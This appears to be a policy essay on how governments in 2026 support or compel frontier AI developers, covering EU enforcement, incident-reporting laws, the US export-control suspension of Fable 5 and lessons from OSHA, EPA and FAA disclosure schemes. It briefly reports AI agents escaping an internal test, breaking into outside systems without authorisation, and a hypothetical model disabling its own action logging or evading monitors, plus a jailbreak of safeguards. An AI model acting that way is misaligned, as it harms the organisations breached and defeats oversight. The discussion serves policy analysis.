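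By October the office was also asking about particular incidents. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after cyberattacks by their AI systems. The requests concern OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient.

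European officials had said they would rely on cooperation first and use their powers if it fell short, and the requests followed that plan. An American or British tester in the same position could only have asked again. But it isn't yet clear whether the powers produce better information, because neither the office nor the companies have published the answers.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that the Act applies to companies that place a model on the EU market, whereas OpenAI's agent escaped from an internal test. If the office can't investigate accidents that happen before a model goes on sale, its powers won't cover some of developers' most dangerous work.

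An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, a week before the enforcement powers did. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment delayed many of the Act's obligations for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models, but models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

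The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more to oversee. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the office alone now oversees systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. The office would therefore oversee both Heron and any chatbot Heron's developer sells based on it, but a national authority would usually oversee a product that a hospital software company builds on Heron.

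The European office may not have enough staff to supervise general-purpose models. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. The office has far stronger powers than UK AISI, but its power to inspect models is of limited use without people who can elicit the models' full abilities.

### Duties to report incidents

California has taken a narrower approach. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

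These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the larger developers. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which should make companies more willing to send them.

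The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury from loss of control of a model or theft of its weights. It also covers a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, but only if this significantly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The false murder tip in Philadelphia almost certainly wouldn't qualify, because nobody was hurt and Claude wasn't deceiving Anthropic, and even the Hugging Face break-in may not.

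The European rules cover more. Under the EU Code's safety chapter, developers send a first report within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days of a death. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act about the Hugging Face break-in. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law in December 2025 that gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

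A legal deadline for reporting incidents removes one excuse for delay, but most such deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident. A developer could avoid having to report by monitoring less, so a reporting duty works best alongside some duty to monitor.

Another provision of SB 53 partly deals with this by requiring large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and letting the state penalise them for breaking it. If a developer promises in its framework to test its models every month, the attorney general can enforce that promise, so the developer may promise less.

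### Whether Britain's institute should get powers

The British government has considered giving UK AISI's work a basis in law for more than two years. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that legislation would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and put the institute at arm's length from ministers. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill again in September 2026. But the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*.

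The best argument for legal powers is that companies can stop helping just when a government institute needs their cooperation. UK AISI, for example, didn't get access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. A legal right of access would have solved that problem if British law could apply to an American company's unreleased model.

Supporters of the present system can point to how much companies have shared voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, gave the institute its monitors' reasoning and versions of its models with fewer guardrails. A company under legal pressure might provide only what the law required.

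Parliament could give the institute a right to test models without giving it power to block their release. Heron's developer would have to provide access but would still decide on the release. The law would enforce access, but the institute's advice would still be a form of support. The developer might still be less open, since a minister could use the findings to argue for a ban, but it would have much less to fear than if the institute could block the release itself.

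### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. In the weeks before the release, the US government and UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House about a way around those safeguards. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico article, reports that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback.

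Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

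The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and found that all eight could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the concerns. The government hasn't published its evidence. Anthropic's account is more specific, but it comes from the company whose product was off the market.

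Until Friday evening, Anthropic could legally refuse, but refusing led to the order. After that, it could only comply or break the law and fight in court. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

The government's legal position was open to challenge. Rasser (2026) explains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules that treat giving technology to a foreigner as an export. But when a foreign customer sends a prompt to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

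During the ban, the government helped Anthropic by passing on evidence of the jailbreak, at first verbally, and then working with the company on a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extremely strong. If that is right, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when it acted.

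On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company has promised to give the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, assign staff to work with government evaluators, report significant jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government tests.

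The June action was enforcement, even though it included technical help. Anthropic made these promises while a government order was keeping its newest products off the market, so in practice it wasn't free to decline. In ordinary times the same promises would count as cooperation with government support. Some of them continued earlier work, and Anthropic may have wanted to make the others anyway.

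### OpenAI agrees to wait

The government asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 without issuing a public order. The preview began on 26 June, the day the government partly relaxed its restrictions on Anthropic. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities and told the government who the first customers were. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) report in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen users.

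OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just watched the government shut down a competitor's models after that competitor declined a similar request. If refusing carried a 20% chance of an 18-day shutdown, the expected loss would have been about three and a half days of sales, along with a risk of lasting damage to customers' trust. The delay cost OpenAI about two weeks of broad sales. On lost sales alone, it should have refused unless it thought a shutdown was likely or would last much longer. It may have thought so, or it may have cared more about its relationship with the administration.

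OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company accepted the delay as the best route to a broad launch within weeks. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for that launch.

There is little sign that the American government helped OpenAI in return. The company used the preview to test its safeguards with real customers, which may have been worthwhile, but it could have done so without officials. Nobody has named a fault that the government helped to fix in those two weeks. The request therefore falls between support and enforcement, because it changed the company's decision but came with no known legal force or technical help.

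### Promises with deadlines

In September, President Trump and six companies agreed on a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking, bring in outside evaluators and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

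The original agreement had no deadlines. The White House published some after meeting with the companies in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

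Dates make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise. But a company can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, and the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish. The commitments would be more useful if they specified who chooses the auditors, what they can see and whether they publish anything. An auditor paid by a developer and shown only what the developer selects could easily produce a reassuring report on Heron.

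Companies could evidently refuse to join, as Microsoft and Amazon aren't among the six signatories. The accord has no penalty for staying out or falling behind, so the pressure is informal. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed on the deadlines, had earlier called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" during a dispute over military use of its models, according to Rasser. A company in that position might hesitate to miss a deadline.

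The accord isn't really support either, because the government gives the companies nothing they can use to evaluate or repair a model. The companies have to find and pay for auditors themselves. The accord is closer to self-regulation that the government encourages and announces. A public promise can still have legal consequences, since American consumer-protection law lets authorities act against companies that deceive their customers. However, Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

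### Whether this amounts to licensing

A licensing system requires companies to get permission before selling a product and punishes those that sell without it. Critics from different political camps argue that the United States now has such a system for its most capable models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, called it "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" on the day GPT-5.6 entered its preview.

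The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it argues that the steps together will influence later developers, who have seen the government punish one company, get the next to limit its release and then approve the wider launch. It also warns that a secret process invites abuse, since a president could in theory approve one political party as a trusted partner and leave out the other, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival's.

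The section on model releases in Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Officials had considered going further. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had suggested approving models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Industry and other parts of the White House objected, and CSIS considered the final order even milder than the previous draft.

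David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, also presented the June controls as a temporary response to one problem. According to InfoQ (2026), he wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue so that Fable could return to general release "as soon as possible". The government lifted the controls within three weeks.

Both accounts are partly right. The order creates no duty to ask for permission, and a temporary order against one developer isn't a licensing system. But the June letter did literally impose a licence requirement, and the GPT-5.6 release shows that a request alone had influence two weeks later. The government was still clearing trusted partners in September. Heron's developer would be unwise to launch a model with strong hacking abilities against the administration's wishes, even though the order doesn't require permission. For such models, the critics' description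 seems more accurate.

In one respect the arrangement is worse for a developer than a formal licence, because an ordinary licensing law would make its criteria, deadlines and route of appeal public. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Adam Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a secret American rule could prevent UK AISI from testing Heron.

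In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, CEI, a free-market group, praises the order's formal rejection of licensing but worries about hints of a growing government role in choosing trusted partners. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the order creates a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a good mandatory system would need. The same test could help a developer decide whether to release a model or help an official forbid the release.

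### The case for keeping help voluntary

Supporters of voluntary help argue that models change faster than laws. A legislature writing detailed testing rules in 2024 would probably have focused on chatbots and said little about agents that can break into other companies' systems. UK AISI can write a new test as soon as it learns of a new danger, and a developer can try a fix without waiting for a regulator to approve it. The dozens of vulnerabilities that UK AISI found with OpenAI and Anthropic show that this approach can work.

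They also worry about the cost of regulation. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion but 20% for one earning $100 million. Smaller developers might give up, leaving customers with less choice. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the September accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

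The weakness of this position is that the companies most in need of help can refuse it. Voluntary systems also depend on goodwill between particular people, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how quickly that can disappear. The events of June suggest that, without a law for emergencies, a worried government may go beyond offering advice and use whatever law is available, even one that Congress wrote for exports.

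### The case for binding rules

Binding rules would at least apply to every company above a threshold. In Duball's article, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race will reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. A developer that spends an extra month testing Heron may lose customers to a rival that skips such testing. Requiring both to test would remove that disadvantage.

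Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of AI models, with emergency powers, protection against industry influence and enough funding. Its remedies would be proportionate, with options between doing nothing and shutting a model down. For a narrow jailbreak like the one in Fable, the agency might set a deadline for a new classifier while the model stayed available. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

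Some of the companies want binding rules too. While complying with the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. In November 2026 Amodei proposed much more detailed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

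These proposals would apply earlier than most of the powers discussed so far. The EU can restrict a model on the market, and the June order stopped Anthropic from providing models it had already released. Under Amodei's plan, officials could stop Heron's successor before it existed. Intervening that early makes sense if the main danger comes from using a powerful model inside the company, because internal use involves no release decision for the government to act on. But officials would have to judge the risk of a model that nobody can yet test, so they seem likely to stop some safe models and allow some dangerous ones.

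Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was asking for rules that would suit it. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic already employs many evaluators and could bear the cost more easily than a new competitor. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by exempting small developers from the strictest requirements, as SB 53 does, and by publishing the criteria for blocking a training run. They should also be wary of letting the largest companies write the tests.

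But capture can also happen without rules. Rasser points out that in June one company's unpublished findings led the government to shut down another company's product, without any known independent check, which he considers a form of capture. Sacks's objection is therefore a better argument for designing a law carefully than for relying on private conversations between officials and chief executives.

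### Combining the two

A government could make a few things compulsory and leave the rest to voluntary cooperation. It could require access for testing, prompt incident reports and honest public statements, and keep an emergency power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to court review. Testers could still help with elicitation, classifiers and training without telling the developer how to build Heron. The EU already has much of this combination, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups are urging European leaders to back full enforcement.

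This arrangement seems better than either system alone, because the compulsory part covers companies that would refuse help and the voluntary part lets willing companies do more than the law requires. One serious difficulty is that Heron's developer may stop showing its worst results to the people who help it find flaws if they can also punish it for those flaws. The government could put the testers and the enforcers in separate offices and restrict what they share, but it would then have to decide what a tester should do after learning in confidence that Heron is about to cause serious harm. A workable rule would let the tester keep ordinary flaws confidential while the developer fixes them, but require a report to the enforcers when serious harm is imminent. The developer should know this rule before the first test.

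## What other industries show about separating advice from enforcement

Whether Heron's developer shows its worst results to government testers depends largely on what it expects to happen if it does. Employers, factory owners and pilots have faced similar choices for decades, and American regulators have tried several ways to encourage them to be honest. Researchers have measured some of the effects, but nobody has yet done this for AI.

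### When a company admits a danger

Suppose the developer discovers that Heron sometimes switches off the software that records its actions. If the company tells a public body, it gets help worth *B*, but there is a chance *q* that the disclosure leads to a penalty *F*. If it stays silent, there is a chance *d* that somebody finds out anyway. The penalty is then *G*, which is usually larger because the company hid the problem. On average, disclosure is worth *B* − *qF* and silence costs *dG*, so the company discloses when:

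*B* + *dG* > *qF*

In an invented example, the help is worth $2 million, silence carries a 5% chance of a $20 million penalty, and disclosure carries a 50% chance of a $10 million penalty. The table shows this case and three variations, in millions of dollars.

| | *B* + *dG* | *qF* | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 3 | 5 | Stays silent |
| Confidentiality cuts *q* to 0.1 | 3 | 1 | Discloses |
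| Better detection raises *d* to 0.2 | 6 | 5 | Discloses |
| Both penalties double | 4 | 10 | Stays silent |

Confidentiality and credible enforcement can therefore both make a company more open. In this example, it is enough either for confidentiality to bring *q* below 0.3 or for enforcement to raise *d* above 0.15. Doubling the penalties strengthens the incentive to hide, because the company still thinks it is much more likely to be penalized for disclosing than for hiding.

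Abolishing both penalties would also work here, since the help is worth having. But disclosure might delay Heron's launch and cost the company $1 million more than the help is worth, making *B* −1. Without penalties, the company would then stay silent. Cutting *q* to 0.1 wouldn't be enough alone (0 against 1), and neither would raising *d* to 0.2 (3 against 5). If the government did both, the company would disclose (3 against 1). So a reluctant company may need a promise of confidentiality as well as a real chance of getting caught.

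The formula doesn't include harm to the public. Unless the penalties reflect that harm, the company's calculation is the same whether Heron's fault could cost outsiders a thousand dollars or a billion.

The formula also assumes that the company has found the fault. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) point out that firms can audit themselves more cheaply and effectively than regulators can, but often don't because they fear that someone will use the results against them. The published version (2004) gives the example of Occidental Petroleum, which had to check 140,000 points for leaks at its Texas facilities and analyse at least 4 million measurements. An inspector could not do that for the company, and a government tester would likewise be unable to read all of Heron's logs.

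### Free advice for employers

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and penalises employers who break its rules. It also offers free consultations, mainly to small businesses. According to OSHA's *On-Site Consultation*, the service is confidential and completely separate from inspection, and it never leads to citations (formal findings of a violation) or penalties. Employers must promise before the visit to correct any serious hazards, and they can qualify for a year's exemption from routine inspections.

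The separation has limits. An employer who does not correct a serious hazard may be referred to an enforcement office, though AsphaltPro's *OSHA’s On-Site Consultation Program, Explained* reports that this has rarely happened. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Relationship to enforcement*, OSHA can also ask the states for the names of employers who requested help, but only to run and evaluate the programme.

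An employer can decline a consultation visit, but once it accepts, it can't freely ignore what the consultant finds, so consultation is not quite support in the sense used here. Government testers could offer Heron's developer similar terms, with an agreed date for fixing each serious flaw.

Washington State runs its own workplace safety inspections and consultations and has compared their results for more than 20 years. *DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2022-2023* (Foley, 2025) covers 17,999 businesses with one location, at least five full-time employees and no visit in the previous two years. In the 2022 fiscal year, 427 of them had an inspection and 101 had a consultation. At fixed sites such as factories, the rate of workers' compensation claims fell over the next year by 27.5% after inspections and 31.9% after consultations, and rose by 0.6% where there was no visit.

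Results for a single year vary a lot, so the average of 21 annual studies is more reliable. At fixed sites, claims fell by 15.2% after inspections, 12.6% after consultations and 2.8% without a visit, so advice did nearly as well as inspection. But over the latest five years, in industries with changing worksites, such as construction, claims rose by an average of 13.8% after consultations and fell by 6.8% after inspections. The latest of those years included only 42 such consultations, so chance may explain much of the difference.

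These comparisons also have biases that larger samples wouldn't remove. Employers usually request consultations, so they may already have decided to improve. Most of the inspections followed complaints, injuries or similar warnings, and a workplace that has just had a bad year will often have a better one whatever the inspector does. Foley's adjustments for size and earlier claims can't completely remove either problem. An earlier paper, *OSHA Enforcement Activity Reduces Claims Incidence Rate* (Foley, Fan and colleagues, 2014), analyzed ten years of data and found a decline of only 4% after inspections, relative to uninspected workplaces.

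### Inspection by lottery

Random selection largely solves the problem of bad years. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the regulator had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers seem to have given their 95% confidence intervals on a logarithmic scale, which convert to roughly 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs. They found no evidence of lost jobs, sales or businesses.

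Despite its title, the study wasn't a true randomised experiment. The researchers didn't know which workplaces had been in the draw, so they chose a comparison group by matching on industry, region and other features. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip workplaces. For these reasons, the Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the study, rates its causal evidence as moderate. The department had an incentive to rate it higher because OSHA is one of its agencies.

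The same researchers later analysed a real lottery for inspections, covering 13,251 of the country's more dangerous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* that selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over that year and the next three, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). About 80% of the selected workplaces were inspected, and the estimated reduction among those was 4%, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. At about $3,400 per inspection, OSHA would have spent around $4,250 for each serious injury it prevented, which is cheap if the effect is real.

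*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies from Europe and North America and found a much larger effect, with a 25% lower risk of injury in inspected workplaces (confidence interval 3% to 43%). Many of the pooled studies weren't randomised, so the lottery probably gives a better estimate of the effect's size. Inspections very likely make workplaces somewhat safer. None of these studies measured whether employers became more honest with officials, so they support the case for enforcement in general more than the prediction about disclosure.

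### Confessing to the environmental regulator

The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy, which began in 1995, is a more direct test of disclosure. A company that finds a violation through its own audit can have the penalty reduced or waived. It normally has to tell the EPA within 21 days and correct the problem within 60. Nearly 3,500 facilities made disclosures between 1997 and 2003.

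The best evidence for the model comes from *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008). Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement, or if the government gave them immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Recent enforcement raises *d* and immunity lowers *q*, so both findings match the model's predictions.

It is less clear whether disclosure leads to cleaner factories. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) compared 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with 19,298 that hadn't, matching them on industry and on two years of inspections, violations and enforcement actions. Among facilities that also had to report toxic emissions, accidental and other one-off releases fell by 20% after disclosure relative to the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year per facility. Regulators also inspected the disclosing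 facilities 17% less often.

Almost all the benefit came from facilities with clean records. Their releases fell by 23%, compared with 7% at facilities with recent violations, a drop that could easily be chance. Regulators rewarded the clean facilities with 23% fewer inspections and gave the others no detectable reward. However, the facilities reported their own releases, so some of the improvement might reflect changes in reporting. A company might also have disclosed its violations because it had new managers, who would have cleaned up its operations anyway.

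In *The consequences of environmental self-policing*, a study of hazardous waste, Stafford (2007) also found fewer inspections after disclosure, but facilities with poor records benefited more than those with good ones. Frequently inspected facilities were the most likely to disclose, so some companies may have reported small faults to keep inspectors away.

Pfaff and colleagues found that the violations companies disclosed were mostly minor, which supports this suspicion. The policy's rules partly explain the finding, since they exclude violations that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger. If Heron's developer reported ten trivial jailbreaks, a sensible tester would keep looking for unreported ones.

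### Why pilots report their mistakes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine American pilots and suspend their licences. When it set up a safety reporting scheme in April 1975, it concluded that people would report more if another agency handled the raw reports. That August, the space agency NASA agreed to collect them.

NASA removes anything in a report that could identify the people involved. The reporter's details are on a strip that NASA stamps and returns as a receipt, normally without keeping a copy. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not ask for these reports or use them to punish anyone, and NASA has never breached confidentiality. But NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with names attached.

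The FAA can still act if it learns of a violation in some other way. But it will not fine or suspend a pilot who reported the violation to NASA within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violations found by the FAA in the previous five years. The receipt for the report is worth having only because the FAA does punish people.

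NASA (2021) has promoted the scheme as a model for other fields. The promise of confidentiality seems to have held, but there is little evidence about how many accidents the scheme prevents. Toffel and Short cite congressional auditors who found in 2004 that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for evaluating the scheme's effectiveness.

The two agencies also differ in how they treat a grave danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Suppose Heron's developer discovers that its safeguards have been failing on questions about pathogens, but no customer has noticed. Under its rules, the EPA could deny the company leniency because the fault may have created a substantial danger. The FAA's rules would probably protect the company if the fault was unintentional, since there has been no accident. For AI, the FAA's approach seems better, because governments most need to hear about such faults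 before they cause harm.

### Persuasion first, with sanctions behind it

These programmes all combine help or leniency with the possibility of punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* turned this combination into a general theory. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* describes a pyramid of measures with the cheapest and least coercive at the bottom. Regulators start there and move up when those measures fail.

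An official might begin by explaining a flaw in Heron and suggesting a classifier. If the developer did nothing, the official could set a deadline, then impose a fine, then restrict some of Heron's functions, and withdraw the model only as a last resort. If the developer cooperated, the official would return to persuasion. The possibility of serious sanctions gives the company a reason to listen to the early advice. The milder sanctions matter too, because a company may not believe that the government would shut down a popular product over a modest fault. The EU AI Office's preference for dialogue before formal powers follows a similar logic.

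The main objection is regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Officials who spend years solving problems with a company may start to see those problems as the company does. They may also depend on it for information or hope to work there later. Regulation by persuasion is especially vulnerable to capture because officials decide, often in private, when persuasion has failed. A captured agency might learn about every fault in Heron and act on none of them, so frequent disclosure doesn't prove that an agency is regulating well.

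Braithwaite takes this objection seriously. He argues that without a third party, regulation will be "captured and corrupted by money power", and wants public interest groups to take part alongside the government and the company. Such a group could ask why an official had extended a deadline for the third time. But under the theory, closeness between officials and companies isn't always harmful. An official who overlooks a late form while the company fixes a dangerous fault may serve the public well.

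A third party would be harder to include in AI testing because much of the evidence is classified or commercially secret. Governments could give a few outside experts security clearances and access to complete case files, and let them publish how often officials accepted a company's promises and whether the company kept them. These experts could also be captured, so the government should replace them regularly. This kind of check is more useful in the United States because the testing centre's independence from the White House is uncertain, and pressure can come from politicians as well as companies.

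### Where the comparison with AI fails

NASA can hide a pilot's identity among thousands of others, but CAISI had agreements with only five developers in May 2026. If it warned the other four that an unnamed company's model had escaped its test environment in an unusual way, their engineers might well guess which company it was. The government could still promise not to punish the developer, but its promise of anonymity would be much weaker.

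Having few companies also makes it hard to learn what works. Even a lottery with 13,251 workplaces left some doubt about the effect of inspections, and there are too few frontier developers to form 400 matched pairs. But a government can watch five companies far more closely than OSHA can watch millions of workplaces. It could visit all five and choose at random which logs or safeguards to check, which would raise *d* without much extra staff.

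AI products also change faster than the rules in these examples allow for. The EPA normally gives companies 60 days to correct a violation. If Heron made ten harmful mistakes a day, it would make 600 in that time, and the developer might already have released a new model. This pace also makes a clean record less informative. A factory with two clean years often has much the same equipment in the third, but Heron's successor may have abilities that nobody has tested, so testers can learn more from the record about the company's habits than about its next model.

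The difference matters most for rare, extreme harms. Moving slowly up a pyramid makes sense when an early failure means a few more injuries or a small leak. But if Heron could help someone start an epidemic, a regulator might not get a second chance, so it would need the power to go straight to a temporary restriction. Fines also can't make a developer worth $50 billion bear the full cost of a $500 billion disaster, so governments have to rely more on getting information early.

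Judging a reporting scheme by how many disasters it prevented would also take too long. Researchers would have to count near misses instead, but a successful scheme would raise that number at first because companies would report more of them. A better test would be to plant known faults in the companies' systems, with their permission, and count how many the companies report.

Finally, an OSHA inspector can usually point to a rule that an employer has broken. AI has few such agreed standards, although the EU has begun to supply some. Nobody has settled how many jailbreak attempts a model must withstand, or how often it may evade its monitors. A developer that can't tell whether a result counts as a violation can't estimate *q*, and its lawyers will probably assume that it does count.

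Washington State has no specific rule on the hazards that cause back strain and other musculoskeletal injuries. Foley and colleagues found that inspections with citations reduced other kinds of claims by 20%, but evidence of a decline in musculoskeletal claims appeared only from the second year. After consultations, by contrast, Foley's latest five-year averages for fixed sites show a 21.3% fall in all claims but only a 10.7% fall in claims excluding musculoskeletal injuries. Advice therefore seems to have worked best on the hazards that no specific rule covered. The number of consultations is small and the results vary from year to year, but this is some reason to expect that AI testers can be useful before lawmakers agree on standards.
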